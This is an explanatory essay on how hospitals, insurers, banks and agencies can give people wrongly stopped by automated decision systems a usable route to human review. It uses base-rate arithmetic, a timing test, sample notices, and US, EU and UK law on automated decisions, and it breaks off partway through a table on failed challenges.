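# Usable alternatives to high-stakes automated decisions: how clinicians and banks can override denials and account freezes

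## Automated gates and what makes a second route usable

Insurers, hospitals, lenders, banks and public agencies use software to make decisions that clerks or officers once made, such as whether a health plan pays for a treatment, a drug order goes through, an applicant gets a loan, or a customer can access the money in an account. An automated gate is a system that makes such a decision without a person first judging the case. Gates are quick and cheap, but any gate that handles enough cases will stop some people who met the rules. Those people need another way to get the same treatment or money.

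The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 white paper from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, describes a patient who could not get pain medication because the hospital's software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the explanation herself, the doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief.

She had found the cause, which was plainly a mistake, and she was dealing with doctors, but she still could not get the drug. It is unclear from the White House's two-sentence account exactly what the doctors feared, so the account supports only the modest conclusion that the presence of a qualified human does not by itself give a patient a way past the software.

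### Gates, recommendations and referrals

A denial occurs when a gate refuses something a person asks for, such as payment for an operation. A freeze blocks the use of something the person already has, usually money. Either one is a wrongful denial if the person met the rules for approval or access.

A second route is any way to reach the same outcome that does not depend on the gate's output. A parallel route avoids the gate from the start. For example, a customer who proves her identity at a counter never has to pass the face-matching check. A review route begins after a refusal and can reverse it. An override is a decision by an authorised person that replaces the system's output in one case. The patient with the dog's record needed an override and did not get one.

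Either kind of route can be missing. The White House cites an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone and offered no human alternative that people could readily use, so applicants lacked a parallel route. It also cites a fraud detection system for unemployment insurance that wrongly flagged people with small discrepancies in their files. They lost wages and tax refunds and had no review route through which to explain themselves to anyone.

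Many systems that score people are not gates, at least on paper. Some only make recommendations, and a professional decides. Whether such a system is a gate depends on how its output is used in practice. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for US federal agencies, took this approach in a 2025 memorandum. It requires extra safeguards where an AI system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not a human oversees the decision. The memorandum therefore covers more than gates as the term is used here, since it also applies when an official judges the case but relies heavily on the output.

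The line can blur in pain treatment. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes NarxCare, a product that scores patients on their supposed risk of misusing prescription drugs. One patient, Amirault, had been refused the opioid Percocet before, but nobody had ever mentioned a Narx Score to her. She is convinced that her scores hurt her care, though she may be wrong. A patient who does not know that a score exists cannot find out whether it affected her care or contest it.

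Other systems sort cases for human review, and these can become gates depending on what happens to the person while the case waits. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Its report *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026) covers the filters that select tax returns for a closer look. The IRS had 76 of them in the 2025 filing season. It generally holds the refund on a selected return until it can authenticate the return. Sometimes it can do this from its own data without contacting anyone, as it did for 955,000 selections in 2024 and most of 2025. Otherwise it sends a letter, and the taxpayer has to prove who they are. A family waiting for the money faces a freeze, even though the filter hasn't refused the refund. A sorting system is therefore working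 as a gate if the person gets nothing when nobody looks at the case.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Many gates use a score that estimates how likely a case is to be bad, such as a fraudulent payment or a loan that will go unpaid. The operator picks a threshold, and the system stops every case that scores above it. With credit scores, where higher is usually better, the system stops cases below the threshold instead. A false positive is a good case that the system stops, and a false negative is a bad case that it lets through.

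In this invented example, a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 5,000 (0.5%) are fraudsters. Its system flags 90% of the fraudsters (4,500 people) and 1% of the 995,000 honest customers (9,950 people). Of the 14,450 people it flags, 69% did nothing wrong.

This is not a bad system. It classifies about 99% of customers correctly. The result comes from the base rate, meaning the share of fraudsters in the whole population. There are 199 honest customers for every fraudster, so a 1% error among the honest swamps a 90% success among the fraudsters. In general, if *p* is the share of customers who are fraudsters, *c* the share of fraudsters that the system catches and *f* the share of honest customers that it wrongly flags, then the innocent share of the flagged group is

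*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*]

When fraud is rare, that fraction stays high unless *f* is well below *p*. A bank employee who treats flagged customers as probably guilty will be wrong about two times in three.

The obvious response is to move the threshold. Here is the same invented bank at three threshold settings. The catch rates and error rates are also made up, but they move together as real ones do.

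| Threshold | Fraudsters caught | Fraudsters missed | Honest customers flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 3,500 (70%) | 1,500 | 1,990 (0.2%) | 36% |
| Middle | 4,500 (90%) | 500 | 9,950 (1%) | 69% |
| Low | 4,850 (97%) | 150 | 39,800 (4%) | 89% |

Moving from the middle setting to the low one catches 350 more fraudsters but also stops 29,850 more honest people, about 85 for each extra fraudster. Moving from the middle setting to the high one spares most of the honest customers but triples the number of fraudsters who get through. No setting brings both errors to zero, because the two groups' scores overlap. Some honest customers look like fraudsters because they log in from abroad, change phones, or move a large sum the day after selling a house. A threshold high enough to spare all of them would also miss every fraudster who scores below the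 highest-scoring honest customer.

A better model can reduce both errors at once, which moving the threshold cannot do. But even if the bank cut its false positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, without catching fewer fraudsters, it would still lock out about 100 honest people. Other errors come from outside the model. In the hospital case, the software may have correctly processed the history it was given, but part of that history was a dog's. To get through, a wrongly blocked person needs evidence that the system did not have or did not use, and a second route provides a way to submit it.

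The IRS filters show this arithmetic in practice. TIGTA reports that they selected 2.4 million legitimate returns in the 2024 processing year. That was only 1.4% of the 163.5 million returns filed, but legitimate returns made up 52% of selections, and had averaged 59% from 2018 through 2022. TIGTA also reports that after the IRS widened its filters to cover a group of taxpayers whom some filters had previously excluded, selections in that group rose from 78,000 to 263,000 in a year, and the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%. On those rounded figures, roughly six in ten of the additional returns were legitimate. This was not a clean experiment, because the IRS widened the filters when fraud in this group seemed to be growing, and it had not finished reviewing the cases. Still, the rise in the legitimate share is consistent with the table.

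Loosening the filters also harms innocent people. When a fraudulent return gets through in someone's name, that person goes to the IRS's victim assistance program, which takes about 18 months to resolve a case. Even an agency that cared only about innocent taxpayers would want a filter, along with a fast remedy for people it stops by mistake.

### The six stages of a review

When an automated gate refuses someone, that person must learn of the refusal, understand it, reach someone who can deal with it, supply evidence, get a decision, and have access restored. A review route is usable if an entitled person can find it, start it, and finish it before serious harm occurs. It is nominal if it exists on paper but few entitled people can finish it in time.

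Losses compound across the stages. If nine in ten people get past each stage, for example, only 53% get past all six. Of the 9,950 honest customers above, more than 4,600 would stay locked out, even though no single step looks bad. If nobody can pass one of the stages, the route exists in name only, however good the other five are.

California's unemployment agency, the Employment Development Department, came close to that during the pandemic. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2022), the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser, found that the agency disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, for failing to respond to requests for more information. Almost all of these cases involved identity documents that workers had not sent or that the agency could not process in time. Each field office held an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1% of callers to the agency's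 call centers reached a staff member. A worker could have mailed the right documents on time and still lost the claim. The second stage also had problems, as a review team appointed by the governor found that fluent English speakers struggled to understand the agency's notices.

About 200,000 of these workers appealed, roughly 6% of the disqualified claims, and the appeals board overturned the agency's action 78% of the time. The decision stage therefore worked rather well for those who reached it, but more judges would have done little for the rest while the envelopes sat unopened. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggests that the agency could have extended the deadline or issued provisional payments while documents awaited processing.

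In the same period, the agency lost people at the first stage. A consultant flagged 1.1 million claims as potentially fraudulent, and the agency stopped paying them without warning the claimants, who then had to verify their identity through a new online service. By mid-February 2021, about 409,000 had done so, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. Another 71,000 had given up or could not verify themselves, and the largest group, about 454,000, had never opened the email.

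Some of the claimants who did not respond were surely thieves, who had little reason to complete an identity check under a stolen name, but the Legislative Analyst's Office warns against assuming that all of them were. Many workers with legitimate claims had already used up their benefits and had no reason to respond, and others may have given up in frustration after trying to send documents. In the end, 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims turned out to be legitimate, and those workers received no benefits during the several weeks the process took.

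The patient in the hospital got stuck at the fifth stage because nobody would make a decision. She already knew about the refusal, understood it better than the staff did, and had reached people who could prescribe.

An organisation may overlook the last stage, restoring access, because it regards a case as closed once someone has ruled on it. Restoring access can also require two organisations to act together. After California directed Bank of America to freeze 344,000 benefit accounts, the state did not coordinate effectively to help the legitimate claimants, according to a California State Assembly document. The IRS posted tax returns within 13 days on average after taxpayers authenticated their identity. That average excludes the time taxpayers took to receive the letter, understand it and pass the identity check, which TIGTA did not assess.

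There is some evidence that automated holds can take a long time to resolve. The IRS's *Highlights a largely successful filing season and priorities for 2027* quotes a report on the 2026 season, in which processing filters suspended more than 14 million individual returns. Some taxpayers waited weeks or months for refunds they needed for rent, groceries or medical bills, and callers to certain IRS lines often could not reach a live employee after repeated attempts. A refund that arrives months late is not a usable remedy for someone who needs it to pay rent.

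### The Blueprint's principle and its present standing

The Blueprint's principle of human alternatives, consideration and fallback covers both kinds of second route. People should be able to opt out of an automated system for a human alternative "where appropriate", which depends on what they can reasonably expect in the context. They should also get timely human consideration and a remedy when the system fails, makes an error, or produces a result they want to contest.

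Several of the standards that the White House attaches to this principle apply directly to the six stages. Operators should test the fallback with users who have trouble with the automated system, because they are the most likely to need it. In time-critical systems, which include critical components of healthcare and systems that can withhold wages, help should be available immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs. The White House gives the example of a building manager who can open the door when the card reader fails. A reversal should also take effect throughout the automated system and undo the consequences of the old decision, which is the sixth stage. The White House treats human review as a check on the system but recognizes that reviewers can be wrong, and it also asks for them to be trained and overseen.

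The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described the document as non-binding and not a statement of US government policy, so the patient could not enforce it. It is now on the archived Biden White House website, labeled as historical material.

Federal agencies have had firmer instructions about their own use of AI, but these have narrowed. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum with the 2025 memorandum that replaced it. The earlier one required human consideration, remedies and opt-out options where AI affected people's rights. The current one keeps the review route by requiring consistent remedies or appeals, but largely drops the parallel route, with opt-outs only in pilot projects, "when possible". Neither memorandum governs private hospitals or banks, whose duties come from other law.

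## Deciding which gates need a second route and which kind

A large bank or insurer may run dozens of gates, and it has to sort them, starting with how each one affects a person it wrongly stops. If it staffed a review desk for every gate, its reviewers would spend much of their time on trivial refusals. Using the same slow complaints process for every gate would leave people waiting too long for medicine or rent money.

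### Four questions for sorting gates

1. How severe is the worst harm that is reasonably likely? The organisation should answer for the people who actually use the service, including those who are ill or have no savings. An average customer may cope with a refusal that ruins somebody else.
2. How long does it take for that harm to begin? The clock starts when the gate refuses, even if the person has not heard about it yet.
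3. Can a later approval undo the harm? Interest roughly makes up for a late refund. It does not make up for an eviction.
4. Can the person get the same thing elsewhere in time? Another provider counts only if it does not depend on the same gate. A borrower with a poor score from a credit agency gains little by trying a second bank that buys its scores from the same agency, and a person claiming unemployment benefit usually has only one state agency to claim from.

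If the harm is minor, or the person can easily go elsewhere, an ordinary complaints process is enough. Otherwise the gate needs a second route, and the kind depends mostly on time. A review route may be enough if the review can finish before the harm begins. If it can't, the person needs a parallel route, provisional access (partial or temporary access during the dispute), or a human check before the refusal takes effect.

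The harder it is to undo the harm from a late review, the larger the safety margin needs to be. A bank might tolerate a few late reviews if it can fully compensate the customers afterwards, but an insurer that controls access to medicine has to plan for its slowest cases.

### The timing test

A review route protects someone only if

time to notice + time to reach a reviewer + time to decide + time to restore access < time to serious harm

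These four terms cover all six stages of a review. Time to notice includes understanding the refusal, and time to reach a reviewer includes getting the evidence to them.

Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin, has a 48-hour supply left. Her insurer's system denies coverage for a refill because it calculates that she should still have plenty, and she cannot afford to buy it herself. Once she runs out, she could develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, within about a day. The insurer's deadline should therefore be the moment she runs out.

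For example, a bank customer asks for a higher credit card limit to cover a purchase two months away, and the bank refuses by letter. All the times in this table are invented.

| | Insulin refill refused Friday, 6 pm | Insulin refill refused Tuesday, 9 am | Credit-limit increase refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to notice | 0 hours | 0 hours | 7 days |
| Time to reach a reviewer | 63 hours | 1 hour | 3 days |
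| Time to decide | 24 hours | 24 hours | 14 days |
| Time to restore access | 2 hours | 2 hours | 1 day |
| Total | 89 hours | 27 hours | 25 days |
| Time to serious harm | 48 hours | 48 hours | 60 days |
| Result | Fails | Passes | Passes |

On Friday the route fails because nobody answers the insurer's phone until Monday morning. Opening the phone line at weekends would bring the total down to 27 hours. Cutting the reviewer's time from 24 hours to one would not fix the problem, because the total would still be 66 hours.

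The credit-limit route passes with five weeks to spare, and the customer keeps her existing limit while she waits. But the same route could be too slow for someone who needs the extra credit by Thursday to repair the car she drives to work. The bank can't tell from credit scores which customer needs a faster answer, but it can ask in the refusal notice whether the request is urgent and send urgent requests to a faster queue.

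Average times can hide failures. If the Tuesday route takes 27 hours on average but one case in ten takes more than 48, one patient in ten runs out of insulin. An operator should test a slow case, such as the 95th or 99th percentile, and time whole cases from refusal to restored access. Timing each stage separately can miss delays that coincide, as when a public holiday closes the phone line, the doctor's office and the pharmacy together. It can also leave out part of the wait, as the IRS's 13-day average does.

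### When each route fits

A parallel route suits gates whose failures are predictable. An agency that verifies people by smartphone knows that some applicants don't have one, so it can offer them an in-person counter from the start instead of refusing them first. This works when there is more than one way to prove the same fact. It does little for the insulin patient, because she has no way to get the insurer's payment without the insurer's approval.

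Provisional access would help her. A three-day emergency supply extends the deadline from 48 hours to 120, so the Friday route, which takes 89 hours, would meet it without anyone working faster. Provisional access is suitable when a small part of what was refused is enough to delay the harm.

Whether it is worth giving depends on how often the gate is wrong and on what each mistake costs. Let *w* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *h* the cost of the harm to a person wrongly refused, and *c* the cost of serving someone who was not entitled. Provisional access does more good than harm when *wh* > (1 − *w*)*c*, which is the same as

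*w* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

Suppose three days of insulin cost $30 and a hospital stay costs $10,000. Provisional access is then worthwhile if more than 0.3% of the refusals are wrong. For the credit limit, suppose the bank loses $400 on average when it lends to someone who failed its rules, and the wait costs a wrongly refused customer $20. Provisional access would then be worthwhile only if more than 95% of the refusals were wrong. These figures are invented too, but the two thresholds are so far apart that rough estimates would be enough.

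The formula has two weaknesses. It assumes that the offer does not attract more people who aren't entitled. It also adds the insurer's spending on the emergency supply to harm that falls mostly on the patient. An insurer that looked only at its drug bill would never offer the supply.

A person can review each proposed refusal before it takes effect. This works best when someone already has what is at stake and keeps it until the reviewer decides, as when an agency proposes to end a benefit. It works badly for new requests. A patient whose insulin refill is awaiting review can't get it, just as if the system had refused it, so the review still has to be quick. This approach also takes more staff time, because reviewers check every proposed refusal, not only the contested ones.

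Review afterwards fits the remaining gates, where the harm is serious but slow and the route passes the timing test even for slow cases.

Some gates guard against irreversible harms. Once a thief has moved money out of an account, the bank may never get it back, so *c* can be as large as the whole balance. Provisional access then has to be small, and a fast decision matters more.

### An identity standard that plans for failure

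The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes second routes in SP 800-63-4, its technical standard for online identity checks. In the main volume, *Digital Identity Guidelines*, Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues (2025) tell organisations to consider how identity errors affect individuals as well as the organisations themselves. The standard is for federal online services, except national security systems, and private companies and state governments may choose to use it.

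A second route is necessary even when the technology meets the standard. In the companion volume on proving identity, Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025) allow automated document checks to reject up to 10% of genuine documents. At that limit, a service that processed a million genuine documents would reject 100,000 of them. The same checks are also allowed to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents, so a provider can't simply approve everyone who complains.

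The standard recommends a trusted referee for people whom the checks reject. This is a trained member of staff who can accept applicants based on their circumstances. Those who may need one include disabled people, homeless people, victims of identity theft and people without the usual documents. If an applicant's address doesn't match the records, for example, the referee looks at evidence of a recent move. If the applicant failed an automated fraud check online, the referee must receive a summary of the failure so that they can consider the warning when deciding. The provider must record why it used a referee, what evidence the applicant presented, what the referee decided and the reasons for any refusal.

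An applicant may also bring a reference, someone who vouches for their identity or situation. The provider has to check the reference's identity at least as strictly as the applicant's. A continuation code lets someone who gets stuck online finish at a counter without starting again, which shortens the time to reach a reviewer.

Much of this is optional. Providers must document how they handle errors and exceptions, offer redress for failures and delays, make that redress easy to find and use, and assess whether it resolves people's problems. But trusted referees are only recommended ("should"), and the redress requirements in the companion volume set no time limit, so a provider could meet them with a complaints process that fails the timing test.

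### The legal minimum in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

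Organisations could once get around this by producing a score automatically and leaving the formal decision to somebody else. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with that arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets and argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

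The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that the bank almost always turns down a consumer with an insufficient score. It also reasoned that the opposite reading would leave a gap in protection. Under that reading, the agency would owe OQ no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

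The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. Where national law authorises an automated decision, the safeguards must again include at least human intervention and a chance to contest the outcome.

The Court set no percentage at which reliance on a score counts as strong, so it is unclear how far its ruling applies to a lender that often departs from the score. A later judgment, Dun & Bradstreet, concerns the explanation people can demand. The EU's consumer credit directive adds duties for lenders.

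Article 22 of the GDPR sets no deadline for the human review. Article 12 generally gives organisations a month to tell people what they have done about a request, with up to two more months for complex cases. That would be soon enough for the credit-limit customer but too late for anyone who needs insulin by Sunday.

The European Commission has proposed moving away from Article 22's general ban to make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, which opposes the change. An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to the campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until the Parliament has agreed its own,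 according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 therefore still applied at that point.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires their designers to make human oversight possible, which includes letting the staff who oversee a system disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 86 gives a person affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article gives that person a right to a new decision, and the right to ask for an override still comes mainly from the GDPR.

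The high-risk duties will also start later than planned. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for systems listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says these include systems that assess creditworthiness. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons for the delay.

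The high-risk duties will apply to systems that score loan applicants, but Annex III's credit category excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. A system that freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud will therefore not face those duties under that category, although a freeze can do more damage in less time than a refused loan. A customer whose account is frozen can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR if the freeze is solely automated and its effects are significant enough.

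### The legal minimum in the United Kingdom and the United States

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the version of Article 22 that the UK had inherited. Its rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026 and generally allow organisations to automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

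The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so the rules still apply if a clerk approves every output without looking. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. An automated decision that uses such data needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in contract or law.

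The Act sets no deadline for the human review. Ministers could set one for urgent cases, because they may make regulations about how and when organisations must provide the safeguards. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's public-sector technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that human review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent", but does not specify how quick a timely review has to be. The regulator may provide more detail. It published draft guidance in March 2026 and must also prepare a statutory code of practice, which Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) expected later in the year.

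US federal law has no general counterpart to Article 22. The 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget covers only federal agencies' own use of AI. It lets an agency comply by providing only a review route, even for a gate whose failures are so predictable that a parallel route would have prevented them.

### Is review after the refusal enough?

Since these laws rely so heavily on review after a refusal, an organisation might reasonably argue that this review is enough. Most people a good gate stops may not be entitled to pass, and checking every case in advance takes up reviewers' time with refusals that nobody disputes. Reviewers who see hundreds of correct refusals a day may also stop looking closely. When a refusal turns out to be wrong, the organisation can reverse it and pay compensation.

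Reviewing only complaints takes much less staff time than reviewing every case before acting. The invented bank from earlier flags 14,450 customers at its middle threshold. At 20 minutes per check, reviewing all of them before acting takes about 4,800 hours. If 6% complain, roughly the share of disqualified claims that workers appealed in California, reviewing the complaints takes about 290 hours.

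But much of that saving comes from people who are wrongly blocked and never ask for a review. If the bank's honest customers complain at the same 6% rate, about 9,350 of the 9,950 stay locked out. They may well complain more often than fraudsters, but even at 50%, nearly 5,000 would never reach a reviewer.

Compensation also comes too late for some harms. The insulin patient may be in hospital before the insurer opens her file, and neither a more accurate reviewer nor a larger payment afterwards would help her. The objection fails for gates like that one because the review route cannot pass the timing test, but it mostly holds for the credit-limit gate, as long as the bank has a faster queue for urgent requests.

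An organisation can also review a refusal afterwards without waiting for a complaint. UK law requires this kind of review when police and other law enforcement bodies make a solely automated decision and have a listed reason to withhold the usual safeguards, such as protecting an investigation. They must reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement, even if the person affected does not know about it.

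An insurer or a bank could do the same for its most dangerous refusals by sending each one straight to a reviewer. No one would have to notice the refusal first, the case would reach a reviewer much sooner, and people who would never have complained would also get a review. In the Friday example, this would cut the total from 89 hours to about 26 if the insurer has reviewers working on Saturday. If no reviewers work that day, the pharmacist needs authority to hand over an emergency supply on Friday evening.

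## Giving reasons and letting people correct the record

People who challenge a refusal have to work out what went wrong and find proof. Often their main source of information is the notice. If it is vague, they may get stuck at the second stage of a review, understanding the refusal, or at the fourth, supplying evidence.

### What a usable notice contains

A person can act on a notice that gives six things: what the organisation decided, the rule it applied, the data it relied on, the evidence that would change the result, the deadline for sending it, and a contact that works. Here is an invented notice from a lender that leaves most of them out:

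> Thank you for your application. We are unable to offer you a loan at this time because of excessive obligations in relation to income. If you have any questions, please contact customer services.

And here is a usable version, also invented. A real one would need some standard legal wording as well.

> We have refused your application of 3 March for a $12,000 loan because, by our calculation, your monthly debt payments are 47.5% of your monthly income before tax, and our limit is 40%. You met all our other rules. We used an income of $4,000 a month, from your application, and debt payments of $1,900 a month, from your credit report: $1,100 for a home loan, $450 for a car loan and $350 for a student loan. If any of these figures is wrong or out of date, please send us proof, such as a letter from a lender confirming that you have paid off a loan. We will approve your application if the correct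 payments are $1,600 a month or less. Please reply by 10 April, by email or at any branch, or call 555-0142 between 8 am and 8 pm on any day. A loan officer who can reverse this decision will answer within two working days.

Suppose the borrower finished paying for her car in January. From the first notice, she would probably conclude that she owes too much. In the second, she can see the car loan on the list, and with one letter from the car lender she can get her payments corrected to $1,450, or 36% of her income. Without the sentence about the other rules, she might correct the error and then be refused again for a reason the lender had withheld.

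Some organisations can't fully explain their decisions. A bank that has frozen an account may be legally barred from revealing that it reported the customer on suspicion of a crime. It can still tell the customer which documents to bring, where to take them and by when.

### Adverse action notices in the United States

US law calls a refusal of credit, or an unfavourable change to an existing account, an adverse action. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just cite its internal policies or a failed credit score. (Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people, likewise requires its private plans to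 give specific reasons when they deny care.)

The duty to give notice can begin before anyone fills in a form. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, gives the example of a lender that tells someone it would not approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy on their record. The CFPB treats this as a denied application, so the lender owes the person a notice.

However, the regulation requires less detail than the borrower needs. The CFPB's official commentary sets no number of reasons and discourages lenders from giving more than four. It also lets a lender name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The phrase in the vague notice above, "excessive obligations in relation to income", comes from the regulation's sample form. According to the regulation's appendix, as reproduced by CustomsMobile,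 proper use of that form satisfies the duty to give reasons. A lender can therefore comply without revealing the 40% limit, the $1,900 or the car loan.

The CFPB had tried to use this rule to get better explanations of automated decisions. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, Circular 2022-03 dealt with lenders that use complex algorithms, including machine learning. The CFPB held that these lenders still had to give specific reasons, even if their model made the reasons hard to identify. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on the sample form if that reason did not accurately describe why they had refused.

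The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" (quoted in America's Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*), but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. NCLC (2025), a US consumer law centre, explains how lawyers can still use them in court.

Withdrawing the circulars did not change the Act or Regulation B. A lender that uses a machine-learning model must still give the specific principal reasons for an adverse decision, and "the algorithm decided" does not qualify. But applicants have lost a regulator's published statement of how the rule applies to such models, which they could have quoted to a lender without hiring a lawyer.

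### Disputing a credit report

The mistake in the borrower's case was in her credit report. When a lender relies on a credit report to refuse an application, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute any errors in it.

The agency generally has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if the person sends more information during that time. Within five business days, it must send the dispute to the company that supplied the data. It must report the result within five business days of finishing the investigation, and correct or delete any information that it finds inaccurate or can't verify.

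That is too slow for many loans. If the borrower needs the $12,000 within three weeks, a dispute that takes the full 30 days will end too late. A corrected report doesn't reopen her application either. If the agency deletes the car loan, she can ask it to notify lenders that received her report in the previous six months, but the Act doesn't require any of them to reconsider, so she has to go back and ask them to.

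A lender can avoid most of this delay by accepting the car lender's letter directly, as in the usable notice, without waiting for the agency to correct the report. The borrower should still file the dispute, because the next lender will buy the same report.

The CFPB also withdrew much of its guidance on disputes on the same day in May 2025, though the duties in the Act still apply. The withdrawn documents include a 2022 circular on reasonable investigations, two older bulletins on investigating disputed information, and a 2021 opinion on agencies that match records to people by name alone.

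### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

EU law gives people a right to more detail about automated decisions, although they may have to fight for it. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) set out what they can demand in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator had refused the contract to an Austrian customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy enough.

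In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. Austria's data protection authority ordered it to explain more. The agency went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. But the Vienna city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, although it had told CK nothing new.

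CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert asked for the data the agency had used about CK, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also asked for scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's answers.

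The CJEU based its ruling on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggested that a company could instead explain how far the result would have changed with different data.

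A company that claims a trade secret must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally refused access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. The authority or court could still decide against CK on some points.

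The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after CK's win in Austria, and her case still had to go back to Vienna. Few people will pursue a €10 phone contract that far. The ruling will help most if companies change what they tell people at the start.

### What a counterfactual explanation leaves out

Computer scientists would call the Court's suggestion a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the data that would have produced a different decision. The borrower's lender could have written, "With an income of $4,750 a month, you would have been approved." This is true, since $1,900 is 40% of $4,750, and easy to understand. The lender can also produce it without examining the model's inner workings.

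But with that explanation, she would try to earn another $750 a month when she already qualified. The lender could also have told her that she would have been approved with debt payments of $1,600. She would then have spotted the error, because she knows she pays $1,450. Both explanations are correct, and which one she gets depends on how the software selects them.

Such software usually looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, so it has to compare dollars of income with dollars of debt. A common method is to divide each change by how much that figure typically varies among applicants. If incomes typically vary by $2,000 and debt payments by $500, the $750 income change counts as 750/2,000 = 0.375 and the $300 debt change as 300/500 = 0.6. The software would choose the income sentence because 0.375 is smaller, and the explanation would not mention the paid-off car loan.

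In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) discuss a similar mortgage applicant, whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. They distinguish two purposes of an explanation. Recourse helps a person get a different decision next time, assuming the last one was sound. Contestability gives a person grounds to challenge the decision already made. Counterfactuals are much better suited to recourse than to contestability.

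*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) uses notation that makes the reason clearer. Let *x* be the borrower's true data and *x̃* the data on file. The lender's model uses *x̃* to make a decision, *d̂*(*x̃*). The decision her true data warrant is *d*(*x*), which is to approve if the real probability of repayment, given *x*, is above the lender's threshold. A counterfactual is a different set of data, *x′*, for which the model's decision *d̂*(*x′*) differs from *d̂*(*x̃*). Both decisions come from the model, so comparing them can't show whether *d̂*(*x̃*) matches *d*(*x*).

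### Explanation without evidence

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, places this problem in a list of five ways in which a challenge can fail:

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opacity | A lender refuses an application without a reason | An explanation |
| Explanation without evidence | An applicant hears "insufficient credit history" but can't check it | Access to evidence |
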